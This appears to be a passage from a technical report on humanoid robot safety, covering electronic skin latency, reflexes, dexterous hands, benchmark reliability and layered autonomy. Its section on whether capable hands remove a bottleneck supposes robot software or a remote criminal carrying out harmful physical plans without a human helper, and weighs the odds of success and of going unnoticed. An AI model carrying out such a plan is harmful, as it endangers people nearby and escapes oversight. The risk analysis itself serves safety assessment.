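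Software then compresses the maps and classifies them. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site that covered the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that the system recognised ten categories of object with 98.2% accuracy after shrinking the data 268-fold. Measurement through interpretation took about 23 ms. If the readout time in the earlier preprint still holds, compression and recognition account for roughly 12 ms of that. The 23 ms does not include the motor command or the motor's response.

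Despite their number, the sensing points would not cover a whole robot. Li and colleagues report 156 points per square centimetre, spaced 0.8 mm apart, which makes the main array less than 8 cm wide. Chip.pl reports up to 1,110 points per square centimetre, which probably describes the finest patch in the published version. A person the size of an average humanoid has about 1.7 square metres of skin, and covering that area at the lower density would take about 2.7 million points. The suit in *ReflexArc* has one point per square centimetre, so it would need about 17,000 to cover the same area.

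Durability is also unproven outside the laboratory. A test unit survived 100,000 presses at moderate pressure, but a hand closing every ten seconds would reach that number in under twelve days. Chip.pl also reports that the encoding and decoding electronics are still fairly large, and that dirt and abrasion remain unsolved problems.

### What happens during the delay

An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 23 mm in the 23 ms before it can start to brake. If it then slows at 10 m/s², about as hard as a car in an emergency stop, it takes another 50 mm and a tenth of a second to stop. This total overrun of 73 mm hardly matters if the arm has brushed a loose sleeve, but it matters a great deal if the person's back is against a wall.

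The spring model behind the contact-force limits shows how quickly the force builds up. Take an arm with an effective mass M of 10 kg that hits a pinned chest of stiffness k at speed v, with motors that neither push nor brake. The force after time t is

F = v√(kM) × sin(t√(k/M))

At 1 m/s, and with the chest stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre used earlier, the force is 500 sin(50t) newtons, with t in seconds.

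| Time after contact | Stage | Force on the pinned chest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 ms | One reading of the suit in *ReflexArc* | 83 N |
| 5.7 ms | Force reaches the limit for a pinned chest | 140 N |
| 10 ms | Latest time at which the motors in *ReflexArc* start to withdraw | 240 N |
| 23 ms | NI-skin has interpreted the touch | 456 N |
| 31 ms | Force peaks | 500 N |

The arm exceeds the force limit before either system could move a motor. By the time NI-skin has classified the touch, the force has passed 90% of its peak. Electronic skin therefore cannot replace a speed limit near a wall or worktop. Below the permitted 0.28 m/s, the same arm would stay within the force limit without any skin.

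Touch-sensing skin can still prevent much of the harm that follows the first blow. If a robot's arm is clamping someone, a touch sensor can stop the motors in a fraction of a second, long before a bystander could press the emergency button. Soft skin also cushions the blow a little, even if its electronics fail. Preventing the first blow requires cameras or other sensors that detect a person at a distance.

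### An arm that detects a hidden hand

EmArm, built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, has a soft tactile layer over its upper arm and forearm. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Develop Robotic Arm That Can Feel Touch, Recognize Tickling* gives the layer's area as more than 71,000 square millimetres, slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper. Tiny cameras inside the arm track how force spreads across the layer, which avoids much of the wiring that an electronic skin needs. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, software combines the joint angles with the position, area, force and number of contacts, and sends the result directly to the motion control. Shen Yajing led the work, which appeared in *Nature Sensors* in July 2026.

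The arm's published spatial resolution is 0.085 mm, but it can distinguish two simultaneous contacts only if they are at least 18.2 mm apart. The second figure is the relevant one for determining whether the arm has hit one finger or two. The skin of a human arm is less precise, requiring a separation of 30 to 50 mm according to IBTimes UK.

EmArm also recognised stroking, pinching, poking, tickling and hitting with up to 99.8% accuracy. The test had only those five possible answers, and contact with a person wedged between the arm and a table might not match any of them. News coverage has confused the meaning of another figure, 97.9%. Geekweek's *Robot zyskał zmysł dotyku. Naukowcy pokryli go skórą* reports it as the arm's sensitivity to touch, while IBTimes UK's fuller account gives it as the fidelity that the sensing kept under interference from light, heat, humidity, sound and electromagnetic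 fields.

In the demonstration most useful for safety, an obstacle such as a human hand entered EmArm's path where its vision system could not detect it. The arm touched the obstacle, stopped, checked whether it was still there and planned a new route. An arm that relied on vision alone would probably have kept pushing. The test is good evidence that touch can end a collision, but EmArm had to run into the obstacle to detect it. The news reports give neither the speed nor the force of the contact, so it is unclear how gentle the collision was.

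### Reflexes

A reflex saves time by acting before the main computer has interpreted the touch. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, an earlier paper, demonstrated an escape reflex in a robotic arm. It explains that sending every reading to a central processor takes wiring and time, and makes the system less tolerant of faults.

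A skin described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) applies this idea to robots that work with people. New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* credits the skin to the Technical University of Munich and unnamed collaborators, but City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) credits it to Yu's team and names the postdoctoral researcher Gao Yuyu. The university's page is better evidence because it names the people involved.

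*Robots are getting neuromorphic skin that can feel pain*, by Jacobs, describes a skin whose sensors turn pressure into electrical pulses, with more pulses per second for a harder press. The shape, size and duration of the pulses identify the sensor. Below a set threshold, the pulses go to the central processor. Above it, the skin sends a signal directly to the motors and the arm recoils. New Atlas gives the response time only as "within milliseconds". Each sensor also sends a regular pulse when nothing is touching it, and if the pulses stop, the network flags that patch as damaged. This is a valuable safety feature because a dead sensor could otherwise be mistaken for one that nothing is touching.

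*ReflexArc* applies a reflex to a whole humanoid, aiming to withdraw it from a dangerous contact before the first pressure peak. Such a contact stands out clearly only after two or three readings, which is too late, so the software has to recognise it from the first reading, while the contact is still faint and the robot's movement is shaking the suit. The software locates the contact, calculates a new pose for the whole body and starts to move the motors within 10 ms of the collision.

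A test of NI-skin, close to a with-and-without comparison, showed that its reflex protected the robot itself. When a needle touched the robot's hand, the reflex pulled the hand back before the point went through the skin. With the reflex switched off, the hand kept moving and the needle destroyed some of the sensing points.

Whether such a reflex would also protect a person depends on what triggers it. A contact presses equally hard on both sides, so a sensor on the robot also measures the force on the person. Jacobs reports that the PNAS team based its threshold on pressures that people usually find painful. Its reflex should therefore act roughly when the contact starts to hurt an adult, though perhaps too late for a frail patient. NI-skin's trigger score is higher for sharp, concentrated contact and lower when many sensing points are active, so a broad forearm pressing on a child's chest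 could score low while doing serious harm. Nobody has reported testing this, but it follows from how the score works.

Reflexes may also add risks. An arm that jerks away from a needle could hit someone behind it, because the reflex signal bypasses the main computer and the software that tracks people. *ReflexArc* tries to avoid a second collision by passing control after the first jerk to the robot's learned controller, which uses patterns of human movement to guide the retreat. Harm to bystanders from a withdrawing arm is still an inference, because the reported needle and recoil tests did not measure it.

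A reflex that opens the hand could be more dangerous than one that moves the arm. NI-skin's gripper loosened its fingers when it picked up a spiny chestnut. That response is sensible there, but it would be dangerous if the robot were carrying a pan of boiling water or supporting a patient whose brooch had pricked it. Chip.pl also raises the problem of false alarms. A very sensitive skin would interrupt work whenever the robot handled something rough, so its owner might well switch the reflex off.

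### What touch lets a robot attempt

Touch also makes robots more capable. With NI-skin, a gripper held a soft solder wire 0.2 mm thick and adjusted its fingers as a person bent the wire. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* reports a more systematic test of a hand with touch sensors over 70% of its surface. Across 600 real-world trials, the hand did significantly better on complex tasks than alternatives that did not use touch. A robot that drops fewer glasses would cause fewer accidents, but a hand that can handle small objects can also handle a medicine bottle or a gas tap.

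Touch sensing along the arm lets a robot take on tasks that involve handling people's bodies. In *TACTIC*, Madan, Xie and colleagues combine cameras with touch sensors spread over the arm so that a robot can push and support with the arm's whole surface. Their demonstrations include rolling a body onto its side and repositioning a limb. They argue that using only the hand for heavy loads is often impractical and unsafe. This is plausible because a forearm spreads the load over a larger area.

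Touch sensors make each lift by such a robot less dangerous. No sensible hospital would use the robot for lifting without them, so they also increase the number of lifts and patients' exposure to close, prolonged contact with a strong machine. Whether patients end up safer also depends on how often human carers injure or drop them now.

### What the word "pain" means here

Several of these papers use the word "pain" for a number that a circuit or program calculates from pressure. NI-skin's version is the most explicit. Li and colleagues take the highest pressure on the skin (x₁), the number of active sensing points (x₂) and the steepest change in pressure from one point to the next (x₃). They combine them in a logit model, which in its standard form is

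ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃

where p is the "pain degree" between 0 and 1, and the β values are weights fitted to data. To get the data, the researchers pressed objects with edges of different sharpness against the skin, always with a force of about half a newton. They defined the pain degree by the sharpness of the object, from 0% for no contact up to 100% for the sharpest. The model reproduced those values well, with an R² of 91.1%. But the values are a scale of sharpness under another name, and do not come from anyone's report of how the objects felt.

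Other teams set their thresholds differently. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*, which describes a sensor for artificial limbs, places the onset of pain at a current of 3.5 microamperes because the electrical behaviour of the sensor's material changes there. A different material would have given a different threshold. The sensor reaches 3.5 microamperes at a pressure of 12.8 kilopascals, about that of a 130-gram weight resting on one square centimetre, which few people would call painful.

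According to New Atlas, the PNAS team emphasizes that its skin detects mechanical stress and does not represent emotional pain. A researcher quoted in the University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* calls the word "pain" "simply a shorthand way to explain the process of learning from external stimulus".

Recoiling is not evidence of suffering either, even in people. People start to pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the burn, because the spinal cord triggers the movement. People with a severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick they cannot feel. A robot's reflex resembles this spinal circuit, and even a circuit breaker responds to a threshold. Whether some other machine could suffer remains an open question, but a signal that marks high pressure cannot settle it.

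The word still affects how people see the robot, especially if its reactions are visible. The PNAS team connected the robot's skin to a robotic face that changed expression with the force applied, and EmArm can display happiness, sadness or anger depending on the kind of touch. The arm would recoil in the same way without the face, but a wince might persuade someone to stop pushing, which could reduce damage to the robot.

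### Heat by contact and heat at a distance

A full mug presses on a robot's fingers in much the same way whether the tea is scalding or cold, so force sensors cannot prevent a robot from handing a child a drink at 90 °C. Fox News' *The world's first touch-sensing bionic hand with lightning-fast response* compares the PNAS skin's reflex to a person's reaction to a hot surface, but Jacobs notes that this skin senses only pressure.

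Other skins measure temperature. The University of Cambridge's *Single-material electronic skin gives robots the human touch* describes a soft material, developed with University College London, that acts as a sensor throughout. It has more than 860,000 tiny pathways and can detect hot and cold surfaces, cuts and several touches at once, but it is less sensitive than human skin. *Bimodal iontronic skins powered by edge intelligence* (2026) combines two kinds of sensing and uses the same frequency-encoding method as NI-skin. It is intended for robots that assist people with limited mobility.

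Measuring force and temperature in one place is hard because warming a material can alter its electrical behaviour in the same way as pressing it, so a sensor might register a warm hand as a firm push. *A Soft Tactile Unit with Three-Dimensional Force and Temperature Mathematical Decoupling Ability* reports that the usual methods of separating the signals need a lot of computing and respond slowly. Heat also takes on the order of seconds to pass through a millimetre of silicone rubber, so a thick protective skin delays a temperature reading far more than a pressure reading. That delay would be acceptable when a robot checks a mug before handing it over, but not when it needs to pull its hand quickly away from a hot stove.

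Contact sensors measure only what the robot is already touching, but an infrared camera measures heat radiation from a distance and can find people in the dark. Bare skin at 33 °C gives off about a fifth more radiation than a wall at 20 °C, mostly at wavelengths too long for the eye to see. These wavelengths pass through many kinds of smoke better than visible light does, but ordinary window glass and solid walls block them, so the camera cannot detect a person in the next room. Thick clothing or a hot day also makes people harder to pick out.

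Firefighters use thermal cameras to find people in smoke-filled buildings, search crews use them from the air at night, and police use them to pursue suspects. In April 2013, the infrared camera on a police helicopter showed a suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing hiding under the plastic cover of a boat. In 2001, the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager, partly because the public did not commonly use such devices. Thermal cameras in household robots could weaken that part of the reasoning.

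These cases show what trained people can do with the cameras, so they are only indirect evidence about humanoids. A robot would also have to distinguish a person from a dog or a radiator and then move safely in the dark. If it could, the camera would make it less likely to step on a child asleep on the floor. It would also help anyone who took control of the robot to follow someone in the dark. For everyday use in a bedroom, a low-resolution thermal camera may be more private than an ordinary one, because it can show that someone is there without recording a recognisable face.

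## Dexterous hands and tool use

To use an object, a robot has to choose a grasp, hold the object firmly without crushing it, turn it to a useful angle, and correct its grip when something shifts. *Dexterity* is the ability to do this with varied objects. A dexterous robot can cause additional accidents, such as trapping a finger or dropping a pan. It can also use objects within reach as tools, so the harm it can do no longer depends only on its own weight and strength.

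### Holding a bottle

*A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands* (Liconti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests for robot hands on a standard catalogue of 33 human grasps. It distinguishes firm grasps, which mostly involve the palm, from finer work in which the fingers move the object within the hand. The right grasp depends on what the hand will do with the object next. A hand can lift a screwdriver by its shaft, but it has to hold the handle to turn a screw.

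Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an upright bottle of mass m, each with a force N. Friction lets each finger hold up a weight of at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient, a number for how well two surfaces grip each other. The bottle stays up if both fingers together can carry its weight:

2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg/2μ

For a 0.5 kg bottle and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 N. If condensation lowers μ to 0.2, the minimum rises to 12.3 N. Accelerating the dry bottle upwards at 3 m/s² raises it to 6.4 N. A robot seldom knows μ in advance, so it has to press harder than the minimum, but pressing too hard buckles a thin plastic bottle, and the safe range is narrower still for a ripe tomato.

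The formula also shows why a hand can form every grasp in the catalogue and still be of little use. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an open-source hand that completes all 33 grasps but has an average peak fingertip force of only 2.14 N. At μ = 0.5, two of its fingertips could hold up about 220 grams. A commercial hand in the same survey has a fingertip force rated at 20 N, enough for two fingertips to hold up about 2 kg.

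A hand usually needs at least three fingers to turn a bottle without putting it down, because it has to move one finger while the others keep hold. A two-jaw gripper can turn its wrist instead, or put the bottle down and pick it up at another angle.

A robot can use touch to detect when it needs to tighten its grip. A slow fingertip sensor may take 33 milliseconds to register a slip. Even in free fall, a bottle would drop only 5 mm in that time, so the delay can be short enough to save the bottle even if it is too long to soften a collision. Robots can also adapt their force without touch sensors. Pei cites a hand that estimates force to within 0.2 N from the state of its own joints and drives. The broadcaster ProTV therefore overstates the case when it claims, in a report on a touch-sensing hand at Oxford University, that robots without touch cannot adapt their force in real time.

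### Why counting joints measures skill poorly

Manufacturers often advertise a hand by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. Pei finds figures from 6 to 42, with the leading designs at about 20 to 22. The figures are not always comparable, because some manufacturers count only the movements that motors drive independently and others count every joint. One widely used hand has 6 degrees of freedom by the first method and 12 by the second.

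Even a consistent joint count describes only the movements a hand could make. *KaRMA* (2026) argues that neither joint counts nor the Kapandji score, a clinical test of how many points on the hand the thumb can touch, shows how far a hand can shift and turn an object within its grasp. It proposes a different measure.

Liconti and colleagues tested the effect of extra joints by locking some of the joints of a single hand. They compared four versions, from two fingers with 5 degrees of freedom to five fingers with 16. One operator controlled all of them through a motion-capture glove and made 20 recorded attempts at each of 18 tasks, after five practice runs. The score for each attempt was

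0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

where correctness runs from 0 to 1 and speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time. A robot that completes a task perfectly at a fifth of human speed therefore scores 0.84, so a high score does not mean that the robot is fast.

All four versions could pick up the test objects. Adding a third finger improved grasping substantially, but going from three to five helped little if the fingers could not spread sideways. Some tasks, including using chopsticks, required particular joints, but all four versions could use scissors about equally well. None could reliably do the hardest rotation tasks. The team also replaced the glove with a headset that tracked the operator's fingers by camera, without changing the robot hand. Scores fell because the headset often lost sight of the fingers.

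More joints help up to a point. Pei reports a study of 1,827 factory procedures by the electronics company Xiaomi. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom had a 15 to 38% higher average success rate at stable grasping than hands with 6 to 15, and the benefit diminished beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, so it had an interest in this result.

Robots can also do a lot with very simple hands. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government contest for disaster-response robots, 15 of 25 teams used hands with three or four fingers and fewer motors than joints, according to *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (2025). None of the others used a humanlike hand with a motor for every joint. More recently, the American company Physical Intelligence tested a new robot foundation model using only grippers with two parallel jaws. The model could make espresso, fold laundry,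 peel vegetables and slice a courgette, according to *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The jaws can only open and close, so most of the skill was in the software and the movement of the arms.

### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

A success rate means little unless we know who or what controlled the robot. In teleoperation, a person directs the movements, so the result measures the person and the machine together. A scripted robot repeats stored movements and succeeds as long as every object is where the programmer expected. An autonomous robot chooses its movements based on what its sensors detect.

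Endurance tests are the clearest examples of scripted results. Pei reports that the ORCA hand, which Liconti's team used, once ran 10,000 consecutive cycles without a failure. If the test repeated a fixed movement, as endurance tests normally do, it is good evidence that the hand's tendons are durable, but not that the hand could pick up an unfamiliar cup.

Table30, a set of 30 tasks at a table, is one of the larger tests of autonomous robots on real machines. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) run it on four types of robot arm that outside teams control over the internet. Teams receive up to 1,000 training demonstrations of each task, and the testers arrange the objects to match photographs from the demonstrations, so the robot faces familiar tasks in familiar surroundings. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/300, which suggests ten attempts at each task.

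Other tests involve new surroundings or new tasks. Ai and colleagues tested their robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, giving them instructions of three to six steps. They also tested whether the model could fold a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no laundry training, and had ten experienced operators attempt the same task by teleoperation. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, used a general-purpose AI agent with no training for the task or the place. The agent used camera images to write short programs that moved a real robot, and revised them when something went wrong.

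| Result | Control | Task | New to the robot? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues, ten operators | Teleoperated | Folding a shirt | New arms for the operators | 80.6% |
| Ai and colleagues, π0.7 | Autonomous | Folding a shirt | New combination of task and arms | 80% |
| Ai and colleagues, π0.7 | Autonomous | Various household tasks | No | Often over 90% |
| Ai and colleagues, π0.7 | Autonomous | Various household tasks | New task, or new for that robot | 60–80% |
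| Yakefu and colleagues, best entry | Autonomous | 30 table tasks | No | 43% |
| Jia and colleagues | Autonomous | Eight task set-ups | No task-specific training | At least 80% in seven |
| Liber-0, as reported by Pei | Autonomous | 60 tasks, 600 attempts | No training for the task | 36% |

The success rates cannot be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ so much. Liber-0 is the only system in the table known to use a humanlike hand with many joints, and its success rate fell to 10.5% on tasks with several steps. Its developer published the results in a blog post without releasing the model. Physical Intelligence also tested its own product, and its researchers say they cannot always tell which tasks are new to the model because it was trained on so much data.

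Progress on Table30 has been fast. In October 2025, a version of Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 that handled all the tasks on a given robot completed 17.67% of attempts. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model from the Qwen family had reached 45% under the same rules by June 2026. That is slightly better than the best entry from the year before, which reached 43%, but the model still fails more than half the time on tasks it was trained for.

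General-purpose models not built for robots are also catching up, at least in simulation. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 57.1% of tasks on the simulated benchmark RoboLab, compared with 28% for π0.5. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the same model averaged only 22.5% on a different simulated benchmark. This was still better than every specialised robot model listed at the time. However, the model worked out what to do much more reliably than it controlled fine movements, and it almost never succeeded at tasks that needed precision.

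Humanlike hands remain hard to control without a human operator. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, teams had five minutes for each of eight tasks, such as picking up beans with tweezers and weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram. The organisers gave autonomous attempts twice the weight of teleoperated ones. Even so, Pei reports that qualifying was much harder for autonomous systems.

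### How far to trust the success rates

Most laboratories test their robots too few times to measure reliability precisely. *PhAIL* (2026) examined 13 recent papers on robot models and found that they typically made 10 to 20 attempts under each condition, and that none of those following standard practice gave a confidence interval. If a robot succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its measured success rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 49% to 94%. Even a 94% success rate would be unacceptable for a household robot carrying hot soup.

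The person who sets out the objects also affects the result. Yakefu and colleagues say they have seen one model's success rate on one task swing between 0% and 100% from one test to the next. They found that people who had built a model and wanted it to do well learned where to put a box to make the robot succeed. Testers must now arrange the objects to match a photograph. This removes that bias, but developers could tune their models to a fixed set of photographs, though the organisers had seen no sign of this.

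Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, propose drawing the test scenes at random. Their software generates layouts for an IKEA shelf unit with doors, drawers and hidden objects, and any laboratory can build the same layout from a code number. They also show why it is better to test in more places than to repeat a test in the same place. If a robot attempts each task J times in each of K scenes, the variance of its average score is

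(σ² + B/J)/K

where σ² measures how much its true success rate differs between scenes, and B measures the luck in individual attempts. More attempts shrink only B/J. Suppose a robot's success rate varied from home to home with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A test in three homes would then leave a margin of error of roughly 23 points either way, however often the robot repeated each task. This matters because tests in real homes are small. *π0.5* (2025), for example, describes a test in three homes.

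These rates measure how well robots perform tasks, not how often they cause accidents. Failing to open a drawer usually just wastes time, and a robot can knock over a glass while completing its task. Yakefu and colleagues score progress through the stages of a task, such as reaching the drawer, turning the gripper and pulling, but award no points for avoiding damage. A risk assessment needs a separate count of drops, collisions and excessive forces.

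### Accidents that hands add

A robot's fingers can trap a person's fingers. A robot finger 8 cm long that presses with 20 N at its tip exerts a torque of 1.6 N·m at the knuckle. The same torque produces 80 N at a point 2 cm from the knuckle, where a child taking a toy might get a finger caught. If an edge 2 mm wide and 10 mm long carries that load, the pressure is 400 N/cm². In Zanella and colleagues' example, a foam ball stays below 50 N/cm², an eighth of that pressure. Pei found no standard that covers pinching and crushing by hands with several fingers.

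Some hands yield when they meet unexpected resistance, which should reduce this risk. Geeky Gadgets, relying on the maker's claims, describes a hand from the Chinese company Robotera whose motors can turn backwards when something pushes on the fingers. This helps someone with a trapped finger, but the robot still has to distinguish that person's push from the weight of a full saucepan.

Handing over an object is difficult because the robot has to let go at the right moment. If it lets go too soon, the object falls, and if it holds on too long, the person pulls harder and may spill the contents or cut themselves. One solution is for the robot to loosen its grip as the person takes more of the weight. By the friction formula, once the person carries half the weight of the 0.5 kg bottle, the robot needs only 2.5 N per finger instead of 4.9 N. But a hand that responds only to the falling load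 would also drop the bottle if its base brushed the edge of a table.

A household robot that lifts 200 objects a day and drops one in a thousand would drop something every five days on average. Most of these would be light items such as socks and plastic cups. A 2 kg pan of hot water that falls 90 cm from a worktop gains about 18 joules of kinetic energy, and the water may do more harm than the pan.

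Tools make the same movement more dangerous. In impact tests that Pei cites, the threshold at the shoulder is lower for a wedge (about 168 N) than for a cylinder (272 N), because an edge concentrates the force. A tool also extends the arm. If the wrist turns at 5 radians (about 290 degrees) per second, the end of a 30 cm tool moves at 1.5 m/s even when the rest of the arm is still. The control software therefore needs information about what the robot is holding. The robots in Ai and colleagues' tests already use peelers and slice vegetables.

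### Things already in the room

A humanoid without hands can already fall on people, walk into them or push things over. Hands also enable it to open a door and let a toddler out, turn on an appliance, or mix two cleaning products from under the sink. These uses of its hands don't need much force, so the limits on impact and clamping would not prevent them.

Many household safeguards work because children cannot open or reach what adults can. Parents keep medicine in bottles with child-resistant caps, fit latches to cupboards and put matches on a high shelf. A robot with adult proportions and hands that can open containers could defeat all of these safeguards if a child asked it to fetch something. The safeguards rely on anyone who can open the cupboard also understanding why it is closed, and whether a robot understands this depends on its judgement rather than its dexterity.

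A dexterous robot can also remove hazards that people have created. If it can turn a knob, it can switch off a hob that someone has left on, and if it can grasp small objects, it can pick up a battery before a baby finds it. Whether the benefit exceeds the added risk depends on how often each situation arises and how well the robot recognises it. No source compares the two for a real home.

Because simple grippers can already operate appliances, the number of fingers is a poor guide to the range of harmful acts. The software matters as much, and it can change overnight. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares π0.5 with a system called Pigey, which adds a planning layer. When told to move a named object to a named place, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time and Pigey 100%. When the instruction required some general knowledge, such as finding the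 thing that could fix a mug, π0.5 failed in all 20 attempts and Pigey succeeded in all 20. Engineers would have to redo their list of hazards after a software update that added such a layer.

### Do capable hands remove a bottleneck?

A chatbot can describe how to carry out a physical task, but somebody still has to do it. If the task is harmful, the chatbot or its remote user has to persuade, pay or deceive a helper on the spot. That helper may refuse, ask questions, make a mistake or call the police. A robot with capable hands could carry out the plan without a helper, which would remove several chances for it to fail. This argument, that dexterity removes a bottleneck, applies whether the plan comes from a criminal or from the software itself.

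The first premise, that software can plan physical tasks, has become much easier to defend. The agent in Jia and colleagues' study ran a real robot without any training for the task, and the planning layer in Pigey turned vague requests into correct actions. The premise that robots can carry out a long plan is weaker. If each step succeeds 80% of the time and a single failure ruins the plan, a ten-step plan succeeds 11% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%. *RoboLab* (2026) reports that robot models get worse as tasks get longer, and the results for Liber-0 show the same pattern.

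Retries weaken this objection. If the robot notices each failure and can try a step up to three times, an 80% chance of success per attempt becomes 99.2% per step and 92% for the ten-step plan. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failure leaves everything in place, as when the robot misses a door handle rather than smashes a jar. Pei cites robots that checked their own results, tried again and achieved about 90% success in unfamiliar places, though with simple grippers and short tasks.

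Commercial reliability standards are also unsuitable for judging misuse. Pei says restaurants typically expect a robot to succeed more than 95% of the time before they commit to it. Someone who wanted to cause harm might accept a 10% chance of success if failed attempts went unnoticed and had no consequences. A robot that keeps dropping things is likely to attract attention in an occupied building, but much less likely to in an empty one.

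People currently do manual work faster and more cheaply than robots. In Ai and colleagues' tests, multi-stage kitchen jobs, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, took up to five minutes. At first the model could not do these jobs from a single request, and a person had to talk it through the steps. The team then used records of this coaching to train a version that worked alone. Robot hands are getting cheaper. A hand with 22 degrees of freedom is available for about $6,500 and a simpler one for under $1,000, while an established research hand costs more than $100,000. Durability is a bigger obstacle. According to companies that install robots in workplaces, cited by Pei, some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. Leading products are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, which a warehouse robot could use up in one or two months. These obstacles would limit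 a business more than someone planning a single harmful act with a robot already in the building.

The strongest objection is that many harms do not require hands. A car or a small drone can injure people without grasping anything, and the humanoids that have hurt children did so by kicking them. People who want to hurt someone nearby already have more dexterous hands than any robot, so a dexterous robot adds little for them except distance from the act and perhaps a way to avoid blame.

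The bottleneck argument therefore applies mainly to tasks that need varied handling, in places where the planner has no willing helper but can command a robot. Such places are still rare. Market trackers quoted by Pei estimate that Chinese buyers bought about 19,000 dexterous hands in 2025 and forecast 70,000 for 2026, but nobody has audited these figures, and many of the hands are probably in laboratories and factories. Such places will become more common if homes and hospitals buy robots for ordinary chores, since a robot that can tidy a medicine cupboard can also open it. When a robot replaces the human helper, only its software or someone supervising it can block the task.

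## Deciding and acting without a person

A robot's autonomy is the extent to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. More autonomy changes who decides when the robot uses its physical abilities, and whether anyone is involved closely enough to stop a bad decision, but it does not increase the robot's weight, strength or dexterity.

### Four ways to move a cup

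The same arm can put the same cup on the same table under at least four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next movement | Who could notice a child's hand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted motion | A programmer, in advance | Nobody, unless a sensor stops the arm |
| Teleoperation | An operator, moment by moment | The operator, as far as the cameras show it |
| Supervised operation | The robot's software | The software, and a supervisor who is paying attention |
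| Self-planned operation | The robot's software | The software, and anyone who happens to be in the room |

These arrangements overlap. A humanoid may plan its own route and call an operator only when a drawer sticks. Supervision can also decrease gradually. Someone watching ten robots can give each an average of six seconds of attention a minute, and someone who only answers alerts depends on the software to raise them.

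Scripted motion is the least autonomous of the four, but it can still hurt people. For example, a robot replaying a stored kick can hit a child who steps into range. A fence works well against this danger because people can know in advance where the robot will move.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap by Grid Robotics, divides the work that people might delegate to a robot into four levels: a single movement (grasping a cup), a whole task (setting a place), a workflow of several tasks (making breakfast), and a standing role (being responsible for breakfast every day). The standing role is still an aspiration. It would also remove a safeguard, because someone who has to ask for breakfast each morning may remember that there is a gas leak and decide not to ask.

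### From a request to a movement

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three jobs that foundation models do in robots: identifying what the cameras show, breaking a request into steps, and turning images and words directly into movement. Engineers call a model that does the third job a vision-language-action model, or action model for short. An early one, RT-2, produced movements as a string of symbols, much as a chatbot produces words. Physical Intelligence's π models use one network to interpret the scene and a second to produce continuous movements.

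*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes how a robot with three layers of control handles a request to find the red cup and bring it to the dining table. The top layer is the planner, a foundation model surrounded by software that stores its plan and memory and gives it access to tools. The planner uses the instruction and camera images to split the job into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It first calls an object detector, and the software records where the cup is and when the camera captured it. It then calls a grasping skill in the middle layer, which may be an action model. The skill turns images into target positions for the arm and fingers. The bottom layer is a low-level controller that drives the motors towards those targets and enforces joint limits. The planner then checks a new image to confirm that the fingers hold the cup before the robot carries it away.

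That last check matters because a skill can report success while the cup is still on the shelf. Even a good grasp can fail later, so the software has to check whether the robot still holds the cup as well as whether it grasped it. If the user calls out that she meant the blue cup, the robot must confirm that its arm has stopped before it starts a conflicting movement. In the roadmap, a separate event monitor catches such interruptions. It runs faster than the planner and can slow or stop the body under fixed rules, for instance when a person walks in.

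The layers work at very different speeds. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA report in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than the action model π0.5 but took about 285 times as long per call. If the action model needed a tenth of a second, the larger model would need nearly half a minute. A humanoid cannot wait that long to correct a stumble, so the low-level controller runs its own loop. This controller is the fastest layer, but it receives only joint angles, forces and tilt, so telling a child from a chair is left to the slowest layer.

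Some systems skip the middle layer and let the planner send targets straight to the controller. In others, the planner writes a short program that may carry out several movements before the planner decides again. This saves time, but if a person's hand appears partway through, the program or the event monitor has to detect it.

### How long robots work alone

Publicly reported unsupervised tasks last minutes rather than hours. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released models that control a whole humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, with one model planning and another moving the body. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the system can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. This is the company's own claim, and the announcement gives no failure rate. The duration is roughly the same as in Physical Intelligence's tests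 in unfamiliar kitchens, where jobs took up to five minutes and the robots succeeded at 60–80% of tasks new to them.

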